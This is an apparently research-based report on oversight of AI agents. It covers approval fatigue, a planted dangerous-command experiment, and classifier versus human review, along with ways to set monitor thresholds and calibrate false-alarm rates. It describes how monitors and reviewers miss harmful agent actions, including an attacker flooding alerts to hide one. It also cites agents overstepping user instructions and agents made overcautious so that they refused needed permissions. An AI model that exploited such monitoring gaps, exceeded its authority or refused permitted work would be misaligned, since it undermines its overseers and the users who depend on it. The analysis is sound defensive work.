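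Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue directly, as the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of a shift. However, they cite perceptions collected by Alahmadi and colleagues and reports from practitioners as evidence that accuracy falls. Only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their review tested anything in a working operations centre, and most relied on public datasets or simulations. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, also simulate the analysts. Their over-trusting analyst is a rule that escalates any alert scoring at least 0.7, so the results cannot show how a person would behave.

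*Cry Wolf* (2020) noted that there were few quantitative experiments on analysts' performance and offered a platform for running them. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) set out a suitable method: planting attacks in an operations centre's alert stream and comparing how accurately people report them when the queue contains more or fewer irrelevant alerts.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. The company interprets such high rates as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

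The approval rate by itself is weak evidence for that. In the running example, 0.02% of an agent's actions are harmful, so a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.98% of them. A refusal rate of 3% is much higher than 0.02%, presumably because people also refuse actions that are harmless but unhelpful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervened while an agent was working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people were paying less attention, that the agents had improved, or that the users had changed.

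Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that the same people can be critical when they read something, and that they engage more with a proposal they can understand. But a plan gives them more to disagree with. If a plan contained 16 decisions and people objected to each as often as they refuse a single command, they would reject 39% of plans without reading any more carefully. Plans are also written in ordinary language, and rejecting one before work begins wastes little effort.

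Many users no longer see some permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (instructions to the operating system) run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad, since a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. It is unclear whether these two percentages refer to all users or only to those with a rule. The use of such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had tried the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

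These rules make the approval rate even harder to interpret. They should mostly remove routine commands from the prompts, so the remaining commands would be riskier on average and people would refuse a larger share of them. The rules also show that the alternative to poor review is often no review at all. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that every method that commercial products use to reduce prompts either lets the agent do more without asking or depends on a correctly configured safeguard, such as a sandbox that isolates the agent.

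A developer may write a broad approval rule out of fatigue or because the risk seems acceptable, and the settings file looks the same in both cases. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and advise tool makers not to treat it as a stable preference.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and even a fully rested reviewer would miss the harm. Because all the reports concern damage, they cannot show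 how often automatic approval goes well.

### Who approves without looking

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. It was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers who compared changed files line by line were less likely to approve some of the riskiest types of action without close review.

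Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. People who give agents more varied or riskier work may both hear about more problems and approve more, so the result does not show that warnings make people careless. The answers are self-reported, and people may misjudge how closely they review.

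If alert fatigue builds up over months of use, experienced users should supervise less. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions that only partly fit this prediction. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2026) reports four kinds of oversight among developers: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Responses to permission prompts reflect only a small part of this, so someone who approves every prompt may still be supervising carefully in other ways.

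### The experiment with a planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that directly measured how often people miss a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

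The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only six that the testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

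Having both the testers and the classifier check every command would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where the classifier failed. Some of the commands the classifier missed were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

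### How much of the failure was fatigue

Alert fatigue would produce a fall in the refusal rate like this one, from 17% to 5%, but the fall accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had refused commands at the early rate of 17% throughout, they would have refused about 179 instead of 143 and still approved about 874. The decline therefore explains about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Most testers were inattentive, or did not recognise the danger, from the start.

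Fatigue could have had a larger effect if it set in before the first measurement. "Early in a session" may include people who had already clicked through several prompts, and many testers had probably approved thousands of prompts in their working lives. In the larger of the two filmed studies of children's nurses, nurses in their first year responded faster than their colleagues, which raises a similar possibility. Testing this would require a comparison with people who have rarely seen a permission prompt, and Anthropic does not report one.

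The decline has several possible causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If some testers reached 50 prompts because they approved everything quickly, the late group would have refused less often even if no one had become less careful. Testers may also have learned from dozens of harmless prompts that danger was rare, as in the low-prevalence effect, or they may have been in a hurry to finish. A better test would plant dangerous commands at several points in each person's session and give some people a break after 50 prompts to see whether their refusal rate recovered.

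The artificial setting probably made the testers look worse than people doing their own work. They had no code or customers of their own to protect and could reasonably assume that a test environment was safe. They also lacked a reviewer's main advantage over a classifier, knowing what they meant by their own instructions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, most of the classifier's misses on real actions happened because it correctly identified a danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. Someone who had asked for old branches to be cleaned up would know whether they meant the shared ones. On the other hand, the dangerous commands in the test were meant to be obvious, and real mistakes are often subtler.

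Anthropic also did not report how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands in the same sessions, so the detection rates alone cannot show which is better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. The classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4% comes from an earlier version and from employees' work. If it also held in the experiment, the classifier's sensitivity (d′) would be about 3.9. To match that while catching 13.6% of dangerous commands, testers would have to wrongly refuse only about one harmless command in three million. It is therefore very unlikely that the testers caught fewer dangerous commands only because they were more reluctant to refuse. Anyone deciding how much interruption the classifier's extra detection is worth would still need the missing false-alarm rates.

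Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the experiment when it announced that the classifier would become the default. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, but Anthropic designed the study and chose what to report. Small choices in the analysis could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The choice of commands could matter more, since commands closer to the classifier's written rules would favour it. The software developer Simon Willison, writing independently of the company, accepted that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour but noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands.

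### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm had occurred and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 represented damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

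These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurred across all sessions. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual sessions and 3% of the classifier sessions. Then 63 of the 1,000 flagged manual sessions would be seriously harmful, compared with 72 of the 3,000 flagged classifier sessions. The classifier mode would have a lower percentage but a slightly larger number of seriously harmful sessions. Anthropic's announcement does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

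The users also differed, because the classifier was optional during those months. People who turned it on may have worked on different tasks or had better safeguards around their systems. Sessions in manual mode could also include actions that nobody reviewed because a broad allow rule had let them through without a prompt. The comparison is consistent with the experiment and comes from real work, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier prevents harm. A fair comparison would assign users to the two modes at random and count serious harm across all their sessions.

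### Independent experiments

People did much better in an experiment outside the AI companies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day's worth of tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on automatic review by a model. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

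The published figures imply that the groups blocked about 60%, 54% and 40% of the excessive actions, respectively. The first two groups differ by less than the margin of error on Yan's comparisons with the third, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer people over the model or the model over people, but it does show that people can notice a large share of unwanted actions. The conditions were far easier than in Anthropic's experiment, since participants made at most 18 decisions, had practised judging examples, and faced an excessive action in more than a third of their decisions. Because of the low-prevalence effect, they would probably do worse if such actions were rare.

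The group that wrote rules saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average, compared with 18) but approved more of the excessive actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. If the number of prompts were the main problem, this group should have reviewed the remaining ones more carefully. Perhaps having written the rules made people feel protected. But Yan compared designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

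In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check an agent's finished code. In their laboratory, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and in two others the checks failed visibly. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

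Participants improved during the session, fixing 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may have helped as well as this feedback. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Six tasks are too few to test for fatigue after hundreds of alerts, but the results support the view that many misses come from shallow checking from the start, which an organisation can change.

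Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. Success rates on the tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect holds up in larger studies, an organisation that plants test alerts to keep reviewers attentive would have to plant them often.

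## What false alarms cost and where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, so whoever sets it has to decide how many more false alarms to accept for each additional detection. That depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Researchers have measured some of these for AI agents, but the rest are still guesswork.

### The costs of a false alarm

Most obviously, false alarms take up the reviewer's time. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke the user's instructions. The median decision took 16 seconds when the screen showed only a short description of the action, and 33 to 39 seconds when it also showed the user's instructions and a record of the agent's earlier steps. At 33 seconds each, the 500 daily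 false alerts in the running example would take about four and a half hours to review. Real reviews probably take longer, because the volunteers had everything on one screen and no reason to open a file or call a colleague.

A false alarm also delays the agent's task for as long as the alert waits in the queue. Experiments on approval provide little evidence about this delay because their participants answer each request at once. An agent that waits for approval can also hold up other agents and people. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a similar effect in aviation, where a single aircraft that circles before landing because of a wind-shear alarm can strain air traffic control at a busy airport for several hours.

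If a monitor or a reviewer wrongly stops an action, useful work may not get done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested an automatic gate that blocked every action its monitor flagged or could not assess. Of 120 legitimate tasks, one agent completed 104 without the gate and 100 with it, and another completed 110 and 106. Out of 120 malicious runs, the number in which unauthorised actions went through fell from 52 to 6 for the first agent and from 58 to 7 for the second. But when the monitor received incomplete records, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77%. Records may be incomplete in unforeseen situations, because the monitor may not be able to see the activity of a tool that nobody expected the agent to use. The human reviewers also refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests.

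False alarms may also steer agents and their users towards familiar methods. A developer whose agent keeps getting stopped when it tries a new build tool may go back to the old one. Researchers do not seem to have measured this effect. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested agents that operate phone apps and have to answer permission requests. When told to deny any permission that was not strictly necessary, the agents granted almost no unneeded permissions, but they also granted far fewer of the ones their tasks required. This shows that instructions to be careful can make agents too cautious, but it does not test whether repeated false alarms have the same effect. A direct test would give agents the same unfamiliar tasks with and without a monitor and compare the methods they chose.

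Finally, a false alarm may leave less attention for the next alert. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing agents' code approved more of it over time and commented 28% less, although some of that may be justified trust. Practitioners in a study by Salerno and colleagues said that time and fatigue affected how closely they watched their agents. These findings don't show how much harm one additional false alarm does, and calculating a threshold requires that figure.

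### Comparing a false alarm with a prevented loss

Suppose that the evidence about an action gives it a probability p of being harmful. An alert costs F if the action turns out to be harmless, and leads to a review that prevents a loss of L if it is harmful. Raising the alert is worthwhile on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × F

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × L gives

p / (1 − p) > F / L

The monitor should raise an alert when the odds of harm exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the loss that a review would prevent.

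In the running example, suppose a false alarm costs $10, half for five minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour and half for the delay. If reviewing a harmful action prevents a $10,000 loss, the monitor should raise an alert when the odds of harm are higher than 1 to 1,000. The odds are 1 to 4,999 before the monitor looks at the action, so the evidence has to raise them about fivefold (a likelihood ratio of 5).

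Among alerts that only just meet this standard, the reviewer will see about 1,000 harmless actions for every harmful one. Reviewing them still breaks even, because 1,000 false alarms cost $10,000, the same as the loss that the review helps to prevent.

L is the loss that the review prevents, which can be much less than the damage the action would do. If the company can restore a deleted database from a backup for $500, preventing the deletion saves only about $500. A review after the deletion may save only the cost of further deletions.

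Reviewers also miss harmful actions. If a tired reviewer catches only one in five, each alert about a harmful action prevents an average loss of $2,000 instead of $10,000. If a false alarm still costs $10, the odds of harm must then exceed 1 to 200 to justify an alert, so the evidence must favour harm by about 25 to 1. But a reviewer who catches a fifth as much because they spend a fifth of the time might cost only $2 per false alarm, which would return the required ratio to 5 to 1.

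Giving reviewers better information lowers the evidence required. The volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* refused 45% of the harmful actions when they saw only a short description, and 76% when they saw an explanation of what the action would lead to and the evidence for it. With the other figures unchanged, this improvement would reduce the evidence required from about 11 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Real reviewers would probably catch fewer harmful actions in both conditions because of the low-prevalence effect.

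### Finding the threshold on the curve

Swets and colleagues express the same rule as a slope on the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection against false alarms. The best threshold is where the slope equals the odds against harm multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a missed harmful action, in this case 4,999 × 10 / 10,000, or about 5. To the left of this point, each additional percentage point of false alarms adds more than five percentage points of detection, so lowering the threshold reduces the total cost. At the point itself, another percentage point of false alarms adds about 1,000 alerts, which cost $10,000, and another five percentage points of detection catches one more harmful action, which saves $10,000.

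The next table applies the rule to the running example. It assumes the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless actions follow normal curves of equal width, as in the earlier calculations about reviewers. Net benefit is the loss prevented minus the cost of false alarms.

| Evidence required for an alert | False alerts a day | Harmful actions flagged, out of 20 | Daily net benefit if reviewers catch every flagged harm | Daily net benefit if they catch one in five |
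|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | about 1,460 | 17.8 | $164,000 | $21,000 |
| 19 to 1 (the original threshold) | about 500 | 16.0 | $155,000 | $27,000 |
| 25 to 1 | about 400 | 15.6 | $152,000 | $27,000 |

With perfect reviewers, the organisation should accept nearly three times as many false alerts to catch about two more harmful actions a day. With tired reviewers, the same change would cost it $6,000 a day. The original threshold happens to be close to the best one for tired reviewers.

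The best threshold also depends on the base rate. Swets and colleagues give the example of early blood tests for HIV. An estimated 30 per 100,000 low-risk blood donors were infected, compared with 45,000 per 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. If each kind of error did the same harm in both groups, a positive result should have required evidence of about 3,000 to 1 for the donors and about 1 to 1 for the clinic visitors. But the thresholds stayed where the tests' manufacturers had set them. An organisation could make the same mistake by using a single threshold for both an agent that reads untrusted web pages and one that only summarises internal reports.

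Losses also differ between actions, so a monitor can apply the rule to each action separately. In the earlier comparison of two unusual actions, the odds of harm were about 1 to 50 for a deletion outside the project folder and 1 to 50,000 for an order from an unused supplier. If a false alarm costs $10, the deletion warrants an alert if a review would prevent a loss of more than $500, and the order warrants one only if the prevented loss is more than $500,000. If the factory has run out of parts, stopping a legitimate order could cost far more than $10, which would raise the $500,000 threshold. False alarms on novel actions may often be expensive in this way, because an agent tends to improvise when the usual method has failed.

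### Fixing the false-alarm rate or the workload

Organisations often cannot estimate the losses or the base rate well enough to use the cost-based rule. They can instead use the Neyman–Pearson rule, which fixes an acceptable false-alarm rate and detects as much harm as possible at that rate. Setting the threshold requires only a representative sample of harmless actions, and statistical methods can guarantee the chosen rate under certain conditions.

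Fixing the false-alarm rate still implies a judgment about costs. Under the normal curves used in the table, a rate of 0.5% requires evidence of about 19 to 1. At $10 per false alarm, that is the best choice only if reviewing a harmful action prevents a loss of about $2,600. If the true figure is $10,000, a higher false-alarm rate would be better. A fixed rate also doesn't limit the workload, because false alerts will rise from 500 to 1,000 a day if the agents double their activity.

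*Oversight Has a Capacity* calls the reverse procedure, which fixes the miss rate at zero and then minimizes false alarms, the "Neyman–Pearson point". On the paper's 125 difficult actions, this required a false-alarm rate of about 100%, which meant sending nearly every action to a person.

The capacity rule sets the threshold by how many alerts reviewers can examine. If they can examine 100 a day, the monitor sends them the 100 most suspicious actions. Ndichu and colleagues recommend matching the number of alerts to analysts' daily caseload when evaluating systems that rank security alerts. They also define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. Under the capacity rule, this rate can be zero while harm still goes unseen, because actions below the threshold never become alerts.

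One person who spends five minutes on each alert can examine about 100 in a working day. In the running example, the 100 most suspicious actions would include about 12 of the 20 harmful ones. A second reviewer would allow the top 200 to be examined, which would include about 14. At $10,000 per harmful action, catching the additional 1.7 would be worth about $17,000 a day, far more than the second reviewer would cost. The capacity rule treats the number of reviewers as fixed, so it can't show whether adding one is worthwhile. These figures depend on the normal curves holding among the most suspicious 0.1% of actions, where real monitors can do much worse.

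A fixed daily number of alerts also works badly when the number of suspicious actions varies from day to day. On a quiet day, reviewers will spend time on actions that are hardly suspicious. During an attack that produces 300 strong alerts, the rule will discard 200 of them. An organisation can avoid wasting time on quiet days by also requiring each alert to meet the cost-based rule, and can avoid discarding strong alerts by arranging extra reviewers for days when many more alerts than usual meet it.

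### How detection changes with the budget

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, measured how much fraud can be detected at different false-alarm budgets. Their benchmark simulates agents that make payments without asking a person, with prices and failure rates based on real services and 1,068 real settlements. It includes 20 kinds of fraud, such as sellers charging more than they quoted. The researchers set the threshold using only harmless training sessions, so their "review budget" of 10% is a target for the share of harmless sessions that the system flags, as in the Neyman–Pearson rule.

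| Budget | Detection rate | Additional detection per percentage point of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 | 26 points, assuming no detection at a budget of zero |
| 5% | 0.44 | 4.5 points |
| 10% | 0.44 | None |
| 20% | 0.69 | 2.5 points |

Raising the budget from 5% to 10% did not improve detection, but raising it to 20% improved detection by 25 points. This is possibly because the system's risk scores take only certain values, so a slightly larger budget may not be enough to include the next group of sessions. An organisation that tested only the 5% and 10% budgets might wrongly conclude that its monitor could not detect any more.

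The best budget depends on costs and on how common fraud is. The organisation in the running example requires 5 points of detection for each point of false alarms, so it should stop at a 1% budget, because the next increase adds only 4.5 points of detection per point of false alarms. If fraud were ten times as common, half a point of detection per point of false alarms would be enough, and the 20% budget would be best. These calculations are rough because the system flagged only 6.5% of new harmless sessions when its budget was 10%.

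Lowering the threshold doesn't work well for some kinds of fraud. At the 10% budget, the system did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds, including overcharging. Fraudulent sellers in the simulation charged 15% to 70% more than they had quoted, but almost 15% of honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quote. According to Srivastava and Paul, catching more overcharging would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. They suggest comparing the price with a reference from outside the transaction, such as the price the seller advertises to every buyer. Unlike a change of threshold, that would let the system catch more overcharging without refusing more legitimate purchases.

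The benchmark also shows why a false-alarm budget has to cover the whole system. Seven detectors, each with a budget of 10%, together flagged 47% of sessions. If their false alarms had been independent, they would have flagged 52%.

Human review was hardly ever worth its cost for the smallest payments. The median payment in the real data was $0.007, and the researchers assumed that a review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Running the system on the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Under the cost-based rule, a $1 review of a $0.007 payment is worthwhile only if the odds of fraud exceed 143 to 1, and at those odds a program could refuse the payment without asking anyone.

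Srivastava and Paul conclude that a person should review the agent once enough evidence has accumulated, instead of reviewing each payment. They assumed that each review costs $1, but even at $0.10 the system cost more than the payments it protected. The problem disappears for larger payments, with the break-even point at a median payment of about $0.05.

### When more alerts make reviewers worse

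The calculations so far treat the reviewer's reliability as fixed. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that this can lead to the wrong threshold. They modelled an automatic monitor and its human operator as one detection system and found that the best threshold for the monitor alone is not the best for the two together. They recommended taking the operator's workload into account. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, published a method for choosing a warning threshold when people remember earlier false alerts.

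*Oversight Has a Capacity* applies this idea to agents. A reviewer in its model is perfectly reliable for the first C alerts and then gets worse with each additional one. The probability of catching a dangerous action after ℓ alerts is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity C of 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 50th alert, 80% of them at the 60th and 20% from the 90th onwards. A dangerous action can get through because its score is below the threshold or because it reaches a tired reviewer. Lowering the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

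The model was run on the paper's 125 labelled actions, with these results:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if every action is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 alerts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 alerts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 alerts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, escalating everything was worse than escalating 64% to 72% of the actions. But as the paper acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, not from observing people. The paper also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is optimistic given that Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions.

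The percentages do not apply to ordinary work either, because about two thirds of the 125 actions deserved review. Escalating 64% of the actions in the running example would produce 64,000 alerts a day.

The general pattern may still carry over. Suppose a single reviewer with a capacity of 50 receives the running example's 516 daily alerts in random order. Under the assumed curve, the reviewer would catch about 5 of the 16 harmful actions among them. If a higher threshold left only 60 alerts, about 11 would be for harmful actions, and the reviewer would catch nearly all of them. The higher threshold would then more than double the harm prevented, even though the monitor itself would miss more.

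On the same curve, lost attention could be the largest cost of a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer has just reached capacity and has 40 alerts left, each with a 3% chance of involving harm. One more false alarm lowers the chance of catching each later harm by two percentage points, adding about $250 in expected losses. That is 25 times the $10 assumed earlier for time and delay, so measuring the true curve would be valuable.

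Researchers have proposed different curves for how people's performance changes as they work. The model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* draws on *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that people improve as they warm up and then decline along an S-shaped curve. The system in the 2026 paper learns which cases to send to a person while keeping that person's total workload within set limits. It did better than systems that assume constant human performance, but the tests used simulated people who followed the assumed curves.

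In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) use a person's recent record of correct decisions instead of choosing a curve. Their system sends that person fewer cases when performance drops. This allows for someone who gets worse during the morning and recovers after lunch. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They also found nine image labellers whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, but they selected these nine because of the decline.

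As their performance declined, the radiologists raised more false alarms, whereas the reviewer modelled in *Oversight Has a Capacity* approves too much. A tired reviewer of agents might therefore block more useful work instead of letting more harm through, so an organisation needs to measure both errors. To track reliability, it also needs to know which decisions were correct, which is hard unless some alerts are planted tests.

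Even the labels are uncertain. *Oversight Has a Capacity* used language models to simulate three reviewers, who were told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, and had each one classify the 125 actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually considered moderate (0 is agreement at the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. This shows that a model's judgement of risk depends on the attitude it is told to adopt, but it doesn't show how much real reviewers would disagree. If real reviewers differ in the same way, their employer should decide how much loss it will tolerate before it tries to find the best threshold.

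An attacker could also hide a harmful action among many harmless ones that set off alerts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes narrowing an agent's powers or requiring a second approver when alerts flood in.

### Whether catastrophic losses justify alerting on everything

When a possible loss is large enough, the cost-based rule seems to make every threshold too high. If a review could prevent a loss of $1 billion, risking a $10 false alarm would be worthwhile even at odds of harm of 1 to 100 million. With the running example's base rate, the monitor would have to raise an alert unless the evidence favoured harmlessness by more than 20,000 to 1, so it would flag nearly all of the 100,000 daily actions.

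This calculation combines the loss from a catastrophe with the base rate of ordinary harm. The 20 harmful actions a day in the running example are mostly errors such as mistaken deletions, not billion-dollar disasters. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that setting a threshold requires the base rate as well as the stakes. If one action in 100 million would cause the catastrophe, the monitor should raise an alert whenever the evidence favours harm at all. A monitor as accurate as the one in the running example would then produce about 4,400 false alerts a day.

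That is still far too many for a small team, so the objection is partly right. But it is a better reason to hire reviewers than to send more alerts to the existing ones. At a risk of one in 100 million per action, 100,000 daily actions carry an expected loss of $1 million a day. Reviewing the 4,400 false alarms would cost $44,000 a day at $10 each, so a company facing that risk should hire enough people to review them.

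If the company doesn't hire people to read the additional alerts, those alerts may prevent nothing. Roulston and Smith (2004) studied a similar problem with weather warnings in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. The usual rule is to issue a warning when the probability of severe weather exceeds the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. Roulston and Smith also assumed that people respond to fewer warnings when more of them are false.

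In their simplest case, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold t. If precautions cost almost nothing, the loss that warnings prevent is proportional to

t × (1 − t²)

The value of the warnings is zero when the warning threshold, t, is 0, because nobody responds, and zero when t is 1, because there are no warnings. It is highest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. A larger potential loss makes every warning more valuable, but it doesn't move the best threshold towards zero. In another case, where people tolerated false alarms better and precautions cost 1% of the loss, the best threshold was about 30%. Using that threshold instead of the usual 1% cut expected costs by more than half.

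Such large gains are unlikely when monitoring agents. Both results apply when high-probability forecasts are common. When confident forecasts were rare and people disliked false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because few warnings were certain enough to get a response. Roulston and Smith also assumed, rather than measured, how false alarms affect responses. If an overloaded reviewer still catches one harmful action in five, as in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, even unwelcome alerts will prevent some harm. The model shows that a large enough loss does not always justify more alerts, but it does not give a threshold for agents.

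Buyers who consider only the danger a warning system should detect can end up with too many false alarms. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because the devices were distracting pilots and controllers. A proposed detector of plastic explosives in luggage would catch 95% of explosives and flag 5% of harmless bags, producing an estimated 5 million false alarms for each real one.

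A very low threshold makes more sense when the monitor can barely tell harmful actions from harmless ones. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, a forum post that models the choice of threshold, finds that no threshold is then much better than the others, so being very cautious is a good plan. For an agent, this means sending nearly every action of that kind to a person, which is practical if they are rare. A company can require approval for every payment above $1 million if its agents make only two a week.

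If the dangerous actions are common, the company can limit the loss instead. For example, it can require a second person to authorise any payment over $10,000, so that the agent cannot lose $1 billion in one payment. It also has to limit the total, since the agent could otherwise make many smaller payments. These limits make L small enough for a threshold to be useful again.

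## Setting a threshold for behaviour not yet seen

Once an organisation has chosen a false-alarm rate, it must find the score threshold that will produce that rate on work its agents have not done yet. It usually does this by scoring past episodes that people have confirmed as harmless and setting the threshold near the top of those scores. A few dozen episodes can be enough for a statistical guarantee if future harmless work resembles past harmless work, but this is often not the case for agents that improvise.

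### From a target rate to a score

The confirmed harmless episodes form the calibration set. They have to be separate from the episodes used to train the monitor, because a monitor tends to give lower scores to behaviour it was trained on. A threshold based on the training episodes would be too low and cause too many false alarms on new work.

A conformal p-value compares a new episode's score with the scores in the calibration set. If the set has m episodes and higher scores are more suspicious, then

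p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (m + 1)

Suppose the three highest scores among 19 calibration episodes are 88, 81 and 74. A new episode scores 77. Two calibration scores are at least as high, so its p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. An episode that scores 84 has a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor should raise an alert whenever the p-value is 0.10 or less, which here means any score above 81.

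This works because a new harmless episode from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it will land in the top two 10% of the time. This is true however the scores are distributed and however good the monitor is. A monitor that scored episodes at random would also have a 10% false alarm rate, but it would detect only 10% of harmful episodes.

### How many harmless episodes are enough

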